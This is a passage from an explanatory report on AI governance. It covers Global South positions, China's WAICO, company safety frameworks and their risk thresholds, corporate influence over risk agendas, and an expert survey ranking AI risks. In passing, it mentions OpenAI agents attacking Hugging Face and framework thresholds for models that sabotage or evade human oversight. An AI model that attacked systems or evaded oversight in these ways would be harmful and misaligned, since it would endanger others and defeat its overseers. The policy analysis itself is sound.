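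Lechuga López and Lara do not test this hypothesis. Digital records can also help people get credit. Kenya's mobile-money service M-Pesa gave many people without bank accounts a transaction history, which lenders have used since 2012 to offer them credit. Which effect is larger probably depends on who designs the lending system and whether a refused customer can appeal.

### Decolonial AI

*Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, sets out the postcolonial argument, which explains this dependence historically. It uses the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano's idea of coloniality, meaning the patterns of power that colonial rule created and that outlasted it. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, so the criticism came partly from inside the industry.

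Mohamed, Png and Isaac divided the harms into three kinds. Algorithmic oppression occurs when automated decisions favour one social group at the expense of another, as when police software sends more patrols to neighbourhoods that officers already over-police. Algorithmic exploitation covers poorly paid work labelling training data and the testing of unfinished systems on people with little legal protection. They gave the example of Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked on elections in Nigeria and Kenya, where data-protection law was weak. Algorithmic dispossession occurs when rules concentrate power or assets in a few hands, which can happen if a few rich countries write the ethical guidelines and technical standards for everyone.

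Their remedies were mostly about how researchers work. They wanted developers to question the assumptions in their methods, and to learn from the communities they affect instead of treating them only as people who need help. They also wanted those communities to be able to organise politically around AI.

In *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022), Png identified three roles for people from the Global South in AI governance. They can challenge institutions that exclude them, contribute expertise on how AI risks depend on place and history, and offer other models of governance, such as cooperation among southern countries. She also warned of a "paradox of participation", in which institutions include people from the Global South while the structures that harm them stay in place. For example, a Kenyan expert might sit on the ethics board of a company that continues to pay Kenyan data labellers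 very little.

Coloniality is a broad idea that can make different problems look alike. A government that freely chooses a foreign cloud service is in a very different position from a colony, and local elites often profit from the arrangement. China was once a victim of imperial powers and is now one of the main suppliers. A health ministry also can't learn from this history which safety rule to adopt. The claim about dispossession is easier to check, because anyone can ask who wrote a proposed rule and who can afford to comply with it.

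### How safety rules can keep latecomers out

A safety rule can exclude newcomers even if its sponsors are sincere. Suppose every developer must spend $2 million on independent tests before releasing a powerful model. That is 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 40% for a start-up in Nairobi that takes in $5 million. A rule that applied only to the most expensive models would exempt the start-up for now, but could stop it from ever catching up.

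India had a similar experience with rockets. In 1991 its space agency agreed to buy cryogenic engines, which burn very cold liquid fuel, from a Soviet company, along with the technology to make them. The United States objected under an international arrangement against the spread of missiles, although cryogenic engines are badly suited to weapons because they take a long time to fuel. In 1993 Russia agreed to sell finished engines without the technology. India did not successfully fly its own cryogenic engine until 2014. The restrictions had a reasonable aim, but they also delayed a civilian programme by years.

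Proposals to slow frontier AI vary in how much they would affect countries that are behind. If the leading companies wait six weeks before training their next models, other countries get six weeks to catch up. A permanent ceiling on capability could preserve the leaders' advantage. Limits on who may buy advanced chips or use the best models affect latecomers most directly. A government could therefore support a pause but oppose the access limits that came with it.

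### Five governments at the United Nations

Pakistan took roughly this position at a Security Council briefing on 23 September 2026. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said his government took the calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" by a few countries or companies. Jahangir and Hendrix set his words beside statements from four other governments that month, which show how much governments in the Global South disagree.

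Nigeria was much less sympathetic to warnings about risk. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," said Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's speech. He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but emphasised what it could do for health care, schools and farming. Nigeria was still open to some regulation. Okolo and Raji report that four combined bills on AI passed their second reading in Nigeria's House of Representatives in December 2024. One of them provides for risk assessment, safety and penalties.

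India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and use them for its own goals. This is a demand for freedom of action more than for a say in common rules. India can use that freedom more easily than most countries because it has a large technology industry and belongs to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group.

South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo put more emphasis on shared institutions. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted Africa to have a part in writing the rules and to process more of its own minerals, so that it earns more than the price of the ore. Suminwa Tuluka, the Congo's prime minister, said that "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide". She supported the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a proposed fund to help countries build their capacity.

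All five governments wanted access to AI, but their other demands could conflict. A common international standard might give South Africa the influence it wants but limit India's freedom to choose its own approach. Speeches are only weak evidence of what a government will accept in a negotiation. Still, these speeches make it hard to claim that "the Global South" as a whole opposes or supports safety rules.

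### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China offered these governments an institution of their own in July 2026. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) a year earlier, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Guterres attended the signing and said the next day that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI.

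The agreement says that AI should be beneficial, safe and fair. A council of members makes the decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists three priorities:

- building members' capacity through training, joint research and the exchange of technology
- matching countries that need AI systems with those that can supply them
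- supporting the UN's work on AI and development

The agreement mentions reducing risks, but testing frontier models is not one of the three priorities. WAICO is therefore mainly a response to exclusion, though it could help with safety if its training covered how to evaluate AI systems.

Eight more countries soon signed. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam did so on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Of the 37 members on SESEC's list, 16 are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean and three in Europe. A centre linked to the Chinese government estimated that these countries contain nearly half the world's population, although more than a third of those people live in China. By late November the agreement had 38 signatories and had taken effect, at least for Russia, according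 to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*.

China has also asked richer countries to join. It invited the European Commission, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. In November its ambassador in Washington publicly asked the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. No member of the G7 or the European Union was among the founders.

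Supporters can point out that WAICO says any state may join, and that it offers help many countries have long requested. Ethiopia's technology ministry said membership reflected its commitment to AI and digital transformation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). At the organization's first summit, in Beijing, Iran called for fair and affordable access to models and computing power for all countries. It also complained about technological restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures", according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran is under heavy American sanctions, so access to AI is partly a way for its government to get around them.

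Critics see WAICO as a way for China to spread its technology and standards. *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*, an opinion article in The Business Times, argues that the organization can shape how countries use AI without formal authority over them. If WAICO trains Zambian engineers on Chinese models, their ministry will find it easier to buy Chinese systems and follow Chinese technical norms. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

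Both descriptions could be accurate, since a Chinese-built telephone network can serve an African city well and still make it dependent on Chinese equipment. The details that would show whose interests come first are mostly practical, such as how much China pays towards the budget, whether members can spend WAICO money on systems from other countries, and whether the council ever overrules its host. SESEC noted that the organization was still settling its leadership and governance.

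Joining WAICO has not so far meant choosing sides. South Africa, Kenya and Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in July and the Finnish-Norwegian appeal for control of frontier AI in September. Pakistan also joined WAICO. Nigeria, India and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are not on SESEC's list, though the neighbouring Republic of the Congo is.

### Why poorer countries might worry about severe risks

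Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that these countries' governments should take the danger seriously because advanced AI would worsen the pressing problems they already face. They accept that those problems absorb most of the governments' attention. A government that struggles to pay teachers may regard dangerous future AI as a luxury. They define "highly capable AI" as systems that match or exceed people at economically valuable tasks, and they expected such systems within five to ten years. Their definition of the Global South excludes China.

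The paper describes six dangers, the first of which is economic. Many poorer countries have tried to grow by offering cheap labour, first in factories and more recently in call centres and other office services. If AI can do this work for less, companies may move it back to rich countries, and poorer countries would then lose a path to growth that others took.

Advanced AI could also make wars more destructive. Abungu and colleagues reject the objection that armed groups in poor countries will lack the skills and computers to use AI, because such groups rarely build their own weapons now, and foreign governments have been accused of supplying drones to both sides in Sudan. The third danger is repression. A government could use autonomous weapons to fire on a crowd when soldiers might refuse, and AI agents to watch its critics around the clock at little cost. Courts and data-protection agencies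 in many of these countries are too weak to stop this.

The evidence is weaker for the fourth danger, that AI will manipulate people. Abungu and colleagues cite surveys in which people in Brazil, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in richer countries did. They also cite lower literacy in sub-Saharan Africa and research linking less education to belief in scientific misinformation. None of this measures whether a chatbot persuades people in Lagos more easily than people in London, and people may trust AI more because it has been useful to them.

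The remaining dangers are that Western culture will displace others, and that developers will fail to make advanced systems act on human values, which could kill huge numbers of people or even everyone. Only this last danger depends on taking human extinction seriously. The other five depend largely on how AI would affect countries with existing weaknesses, so even a minister who dismisses the risk of extinction has reasons to care about what frontier developers build.

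The argument about repression also complicates the case for sovereignty. Segun and colleagues report activists' fears about police use of facial recognition in Uganda, where the police said the technology had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. Controlling the cameras from Kampala rather than abroad would make Uganda's government more sovereign without making its critics any safer.

### The African agenda for AI safety

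Segun and colleagues try to turn such concerns into a programme. Among African states with available data, only 26.8% showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and none had a dedicated safety institute when they wrote in 2025. Their agenda covers the same three kinds of risk as the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by Yoshua Bengio: malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. It has five steps:

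1. a policy approach that puts the human rights of the most vulnerable people first
2. an African AI Safety Institute
3. better public understanding of AI
4. an early-warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages
5. a yearly forum on AI safety and security at the African Union, the continent's organization of states

The tests are perhaps the most practical of these steps. A small team without a supercomputer can question a commercial model in Hausa or Amharic over the internet and find failures that its developer missed. It would learn much less about what the model might do in a long, complicated cyber-attack, because such tests need more computing power and often more access. Sharing one institute among many countries would at least spread the cost.

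The agenda proposed by Segun and colleagues is broader than the African Union's strategy. According to Okolo and Raji, the July 2024 strategy sorts risks into four groups: environmental harm, problems such as bias and poor data protection, wider effects such as unemployment, and threats to African values. As they describe it, no group is specifically about losing control of an advanced system. Segun and colleagues' agenda includes catastrophic risks but also covers jobs, electronic waste and election deepfakes. This range makes it easier for African governments to support, though an institute with so many subjects and a small budget would still have to decide what to do first.

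They also argue that safety has to accompany the adoption of AI, because African governments and their foreign partners want AI to speed up economic development. A farmer who loses a harvest after following an AI system's bad advice will probably stop using it and may warn her neighbours. Testing the system first would help both her and the government promoting it.

Nigeria's government could object that delay also harms people. In a village without a doctor, a medical chatbot that is usually right may save lives while officials are still testing it. It makes sense to compare the chatbot with the care people would otherwise get, which could justify looser rules there than in a well-staffed hospital in Oslo. But this wouldn't justify skipping the tests, because they are needed to find out how often the chatbot is right.

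### Leicht on middle powers

Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that middle powers should build national capacity rather than seek global rules. Middle powers are countries such as India, Brazil or Germany, which have real influence but do not lead in frontier AI. The argument is attractive because capacity is useful whatever Washington and Beijing decide. If a country spends years negotiating a treaty that fails, it has little to show for the effort, but it would still have any engineers it had trained to defend a power grid or evaluate a foreign model. Capacity also gives a country something to bargain with if serious negotiations begin.

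Jaishankar's speech at the UN came close to this position. The position suits India better than smaller countries, but even India can't build every kind of AI capacity. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that training a leading model will cost a billion dollars by 2027. A country that spends its whole AI budget on a national model may end up with a model that is already out of date and nobody who can test the imported systems its hospitals use.

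National capacity also does little to prevent an accident in another country's laboratory. Brazil could have excellent security experts and still need rules that bind foreign developers, and a foreign government willing to enforce them. Leicht's advice is more convincing as a guide to what a middle power should do first than as a reason to give up on rules, because a ministry with its own experts can also tell whether a proposed rule would protect its people or just keep its companies out.

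## The case that corporate power selects which risks are addressed

A ministry judging a proposed AI rule needs an account of the dangers, and the most detailed accounts of frontier models come from the companies that build them. Critics of corporate power think this affects which risks governments deal with. They argue that a company tends to study dangers it can measure and knows how to reduce. It has less reason to study harms from its ordinary business, such as an employer using its model to reject good job applicants. Officials who rely on the company's work may adopt its priorities without noticing, even if no executives lie or agree on a plan.

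On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on AI. More than 50 UN members have never held a seat on the Council. The two executives could not vote, and the Council often hears from outsiders, including an Anthropic co-founder in 2023. But explaining a new danger to people who know little about it gives a speaker some influence over the agenda, which is the form of power that Bachrach and Baratz described.

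### The thresholds in three company frameworks

A company's priorities are easiest to see in its safety framework, where it names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each and describes what it will do when a model reaches that threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model-testing group METR, lists twelve developers with such a document. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A semicolon separates a lower threshold from a higher one.

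| Danger | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | helps a novice make a known weapon; helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one | helps people with basic training make a weapon that could cause a catastrophe; replaces the rare experts needed for a new one | helps groups with low or medium resources cause severe harm |
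| Nuclear and radiological weapons | none, under study | none | as for biological and chemical weapons |
| Cyber-attacks | automates attacks on fairly well-defended targets; breaks into many critical systems without human help | none | helps enough with major attacks to add severe harm |
| Automated AI research | equals a mid-career assistant for every OpenAI researcher; automates research fully | replaces all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress | speeds up AI progress substantially; replaces any Google AI research team at similar cost |
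| Loss of human control | none of its own, under study | could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | could evade basic oversight and undermine human control |
| Manipulation | none | none | changes beliefs and behaviour enough to add severe harm (exploratory) |

None of the three companies has a threshold for discrimination, surveillance, unemployment or a lawful customer's use of AI to choose military targets. The UN advisory body found that discrimination and the use of AI in armed conflict were also missing from international initiatives.

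A harm without a threshold may still get attention. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on societal effects, and the other two companies describe similar work. But harms with thresholds get stronger commitments. For example, OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches a threshold until it has suitable safeguards, but its framework includes no such promise for a model that turns out to be biased.

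OpenAI explains its choice of risks with five criteria. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (nobody could have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biased credit scoring does not qualify because lenders discriminated long before 2021 and a court can order compensation. A chatbot that gives slightly worse medical advice in thousands of clinics might kill more people than a chemical attack, but it would not qualify either, because the deaths would be gradual and OpenAI could correct the chatbot. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list for not meeting the criteria, though it kept a ban on using its products to manipulate political views. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was downgrading or excluding key risk areas.

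OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An AI agent could destroy a year of Barbados's economic output, about $7 billion, and still fall far short of the economic threshold.

OpenAI argues that a high threshold directs attention to the worst dangers. Any company needs some threshold, but California's lawmakers chose a much lower one. Under SB 53, their 2025 law on frontier AI, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to assess harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped. OpenAI (2026) responded to the new requirements with a separate Frontier Governance Framework and kept its own thresholds as the foundation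 of its work. Legislators can therefore make a company assess a harm it had dropped, although the Californian law and the European code both concentrate on very large harms.

### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

The companies also judge whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject, with oversight from a board committee. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version of the company's framework, welcomes several improvements but finds that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

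A company can also change its safety rules as it nears the limits they set. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of any model at the "Critical" level for cyber-attacks until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, when its Astra model was near that level, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the level.

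According to Anthropic's public log of its own changes (Anthropic, 2026), on 14 May 2025 the company narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which protects models that could help people make weapons. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3 for the first time.

This does not prove bad faith. OpenAI was reacting to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and its new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. It also put its flagship model in the most dangerous category, which a company trying to hide a danger would be unlikely to do. Still, a drug company cannot redefine what counts as a safe medicine while a regulator is reviewing its product.

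Competitors affect the decision too. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection, though it promises to announce this and to stay safer than that developer. Google DeepMind considers a release less risky if similar models with weak safeguards are already available. Anthropic publishes recommendations for the whole industry but won't commit to following them alone, because it thinks a careful company that pauses while others continue could leave the world less safe. Anthropic may be right, but under these policies the level of risk people live with depends on the least careful companies.

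### Khlaaf and Myers West on established safety thresholds

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies corporate power in AI, argue that companies have replaced proven safety methods with vaguer ones. Their 2025 paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, begins with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr separated calculating a risk from accepting it. Engineers estimate how many people a system may kill, but in a democracy the public and its representatives decide how many deaths are too many. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk people already accepted in daily life.

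Engineers turn limits like this into requirements for equipment. A safety integrity level sets how often a protective system may fail when it is needed. At the lowest level it may fail 1% to 10% of the time, and at the highest only 0.001% to 0.01%. The system reduces risk by a factor of 1 divided by its failure rate, so a rate of 0.01% reduces risk by a factor of 10,000. If people sent a model 100,000 requests for help with a weapon, a filter at the lowest level would let through 1,000 to 10,000 of them, and one at the highest level would let through 1 to 10.

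The three company frameworks give no failure rates of this kind. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, Google DeepMind wants the risk to be at an "acceptable level", and Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument".

Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse the companies of borrowing engineering terms and changing their meaning. A safety case is traditionally an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. A general-purpose model has no particular use, so its developer argues instead that it lacks certain dangerous abilities or that its safeguards work. An army might mistake this for proof that the model is reliable enough to help select targets. That would endanger civilians and weaken the national security that supporters of rapid military adoption say they are protecting.

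The lack of numbers is the strongest part of this criticism. A developer could reply that integrity levels suit a valve that sticks at random better than a filter under attack, because attackers look for the one request that works and share it. An exact failure rate could therefore give false comfort. But if nobody can calculate the risk, that hardly justifies letting the developer alone decide that it is acceptable.

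The history is more complicated than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. Starr worked for a company that was trying to commercialise nuclear power, and until the mid-1970s a single American agency both promoted and regulated the industry. Khlaaf and Myers West also treat warnings about existential risk as support for an arms race with China, which fits Aschenbrenner's essay much better than the views of people who want AI development to slow down. The attack on Hugging Face, which happened after Khlaaf and Myers West wrote, makes it harder to dismiss the dangers of autonomous systems as speculative.

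### Weapons that compute rules miss

Governments can also choose a measure of danger that suits large companies. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) criticises the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power, or "compute", used to train it. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots.) President Biden's 2023 executive order singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and American export controls restrict the most powerful chips.

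Many AI weapons need far less computing power. Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on small computers about 14 times less powerful than a leading Nvidia chip. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun is meant for training software to find the radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. If training such a detector took 10 million passes over images, at 25 billion operations per image, the total would be 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, or one 400-millionth of the threshold in Biden's order. Researchers have also shown that software for discovering medicines can design thousands of potentially lethal chemicals.

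People in poorer countries are especially exposed to the risks these rules leave out. Police in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America can use imported surveillance tools that don't need a frontier model. Gupta and Reddie argue that limits on chips don't address this danger and also make it harder for these countries to build their own technology.

Gupta and Reddie add that compute rules give agenda-setting power to the firms that own the infrastructure, because regulators depend on those firms for evidence. This is the least certain part of their argument. A high compute threshold burdens the largest developers and exempts small ones, and a company trying to keep small rivals out would want the opposite. They also trace the policy partly to the security scholar Ben Buchanan, who saw chips as an American advantage over other countries. Companies may have gained influence from the rules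 without asking for them.

Industry's influence is easier to see where the government relaxed its rules. In 2025 the Commerce Department said it would drop a plan to limit exports of chips and model weights, citing the burden on American industry and harm to diplomacy. That December, the Trump administration let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. No agency had precisely defined the weapons danger, so officials did not have to show that it had diminished.

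Gupta and Reddie accept that compute matters, but they want an independent public body to test what systems can do. They acknowledge that this body could become a bottleneck and that its tests might still neglect harm to civilians. Their definition of weaponization focuses on conflict and national security, so it would not cover a biased benefits system either.

### Evidence and outside testing

Outsiders often learn about a problem only because a company chooses to disclose it. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished some tests three days late and that some lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, though it considered the risk minimal. In February 2026 it admitted that ruling out dangerous levels of automated AI research required more subjective judgments than it would like. Anthropic deserves credit for these disclosures, but a government without access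 to the models could not have checked them.

OpenAI invites outside testers when it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. It can redact the results to protect safety or its intellectual property. Google DeepMind says it aims to inform governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Anthropic goes further by publishing reports on the risks of its models and seeking outside reviews of them. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, has had to approve them and has been able to request a review.

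Companies can affect which harms researchers study by controlling access to data. Researchers can test whether a model knows how to make a nerve agent by questioning it directly, but to study whether lonely people become dependent on a chatbot, they need records of real conversations, which the company holds. Privacy is a good reason not to publish these records, but the European Union already lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms. Governments could create similar access to chatbot data.

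### Research that companies fund and staff

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss, Isobel Moure and colleagues, compares safety and reliability research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with work from six American universities. It draws on 1,178 safety and reliability papers, identified among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on making models follow human intentions and on testing them before release, while their attention to problems after release, such as bias, declined. The paper also found large gaps in research on health care, finance, misinformation, addictive features and copyright.

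This fits the argument that companies neglect harms from their ordinary business. A company's own paper on copyright or addictive design could also help someone sue it. But publications are an incomplete record of research, since a company might study bias carefully and keep the results to itself. The study also doesn't show that managers told anyone what to write about, and researchers who join a frontier developer may simply find alignment more interesting.

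Some cases suggest more direct pressure. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google said she had resigned. Choosing which research to fund can also mislead people, even when the research is sound. Tobacco companies, for example, paid respectable scientists to study other causes of lung disease.

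However, companies do not consistently favour research on extinction. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent systems. It dissolved the team within a year, and Jan Leike, who co-led it, left complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety. This fits the simpler explanation that companies neglect any safety work that competes with products. Corporate money is also not the only reason academics study catastrophic risk, since the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has paid for much of this research.

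### Lobbying and election spending

Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers its regulators or the rules toward its own interests. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it keeps out competitors. On this account, AI companies would exaggerate the dangers to get governments to require licences that start-ups could not afford. But an industry can also use its influence to weaken or prevent rules, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls corrosive capture.

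Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly feared an absence of regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. They described companies gaining influence through agenda-setting (in 15 interviews), advocacy (13), influence over academics (10) and the management of information (nine). The interviews can show how this influence might work, but not how often it changes a law.

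In 2022, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI told officials that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. *TIME* obtained the document and published it in June 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was travelling the world calling for AI regulation. Others had made the same argument, and the final act did not treat all general-purpose models as high-risk. But it did impose separate duties on their developers, so OpenAI got only part of what it wanted.

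Spending on lobbying has grown. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in the United States in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. In the European Union, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated in 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying, up from €113 million two years earlier. Much of this lobbying concerned subjects other than AI.

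Companies and investors also prepared early for the American midterm elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund targeted Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had written New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. These sums date from before the main campaign, so they understate the final totals.

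Under Carpenter's demanding test for capture, a researcher has to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry deliberately caused the change. Industry spending shows intent, but rarely more. The RAISE Act comes closer to meeting the test, because its maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million after talks with a governor under pressure from the industry. People can still disagree about whether the smaller fine is worse for the public.

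### Companies that disagree or ask for rules

New York's law also supports the opposite argument, since the state adopted it despite the industry's opposition. California passed SB 53 in 2025 although technology trade groups opposed it, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta disliked. The industry seems to have had more success weakening these laws than preventing them.

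The companies are divided over policy. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and its $20 million went to opponents of the fund that Brockman supports. Anthropic also has no threshold for cyber-attacks and OpenAI has none for manipulation, so the industry probably didn't agree on a list of dangers that suited everyone. But the companies do agree on leaving out discrimination and surveillance.

Some companies also ask for common rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. Besides pausing training in September, it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These steps are expensive, which suggests that the company's concern about safety is not a pretense. The White House accord is much less demanding and is not binding.

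But a company that asks for rules may still choose what they measure. OpenAI favours thresholds based mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives each word *wᵢ* in a text of *N* words the probability *pᵢ*, its perplexity is:

exp[−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*]

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score. Governments could use perplexity to compare developers, provided the developers all used the same text and divided it the same way. OpenAI has published its own scores over time, although they are commercially sensitive, and wants other evaluations alongside them. Perplexity would help detect a sudden jump in general ability, but it would not show whether a model treats women fairly, or whether it works in Hausa unless the text includes Hausa.

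OpenAI also wants international standards, partly to avoid fragmented national rules, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. A single standard would be cheaper for the company to follow than many national ones. It could also help a small country that cannot write its own, or prevent a larger one from setting stricter requirements.

### Warnings that are both self-interested and true

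A company can benefit from a correct warning. DuPont, the largest maker of the gases that damaged the ozone layer, resisted restrictions for years before it supported international limits in 1986. It stood to gain from selling substitutes, but the damage was real, and scientists outside the company had discovered it.

AI executives also have mixed motives. Warning that a model is extremely powerful can attract investors, and rules for frontier developers could make it harder for new competitors to enter the market. But Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and other scientists without a frontier company to promote share his concern. Governments therefore have reason to take the warnings seriously even if they don't trust the companies.

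The critics are more convincing when they argue that companies leave some risks out. An outside scientist can check a claim that a model helps people make weapons, and a rival has some reason to expose an exaggeration. But when no company measures a harm, there is no claim to check. An official who asks only whether Altman and Amodei are right about catastrophe could decide that they are and never hear about the woman in Lagos whom an automated lender has turned down. Whether their warnings draw attention away from her is a separate question that experiments can help answer.

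## Whose ranking of AI risks is used, and whether some risks crowd out others

Critics of AI safety policy often claim that the people who rank the dangers are not the people most exposed to them, and that the two groups would rank them differently. Many also claim that warnings of human extinction take attention and money away from harms that are already happening. Researchers have begun to test both claims.

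### A ranking by 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 risks. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

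Experts assessed only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). An expert who gave the levels 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points would be estimating an average severity of 3.15 and a 15% chance of catastrophe. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy.

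The five risks with the highest severity, if governments and companies take no further precautions, were:

| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyber-attacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
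| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The scores are so close that the order of these five means very little. The list partly resembles the thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks, although only nine of the 227 experts who named a type of employer worked for a frontier AI company. Experts outside these companies therefore share their concern about weapons and dangerous capabilities. But the experts rated concentration of power almost as highly, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no threshold for it.

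The experts also took slower social harms seriously. They thought five risks would still have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. One of the five was environmental harm, and another was inequality and unemployment.

The experts' priorities depended on which question they were asked. When all 272 experts could choose up to three risks that most concerned them, weapons and cyber-attacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them. Overreliance on AI came eighth by this measure and 20th by severity.

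### Where the experts come from

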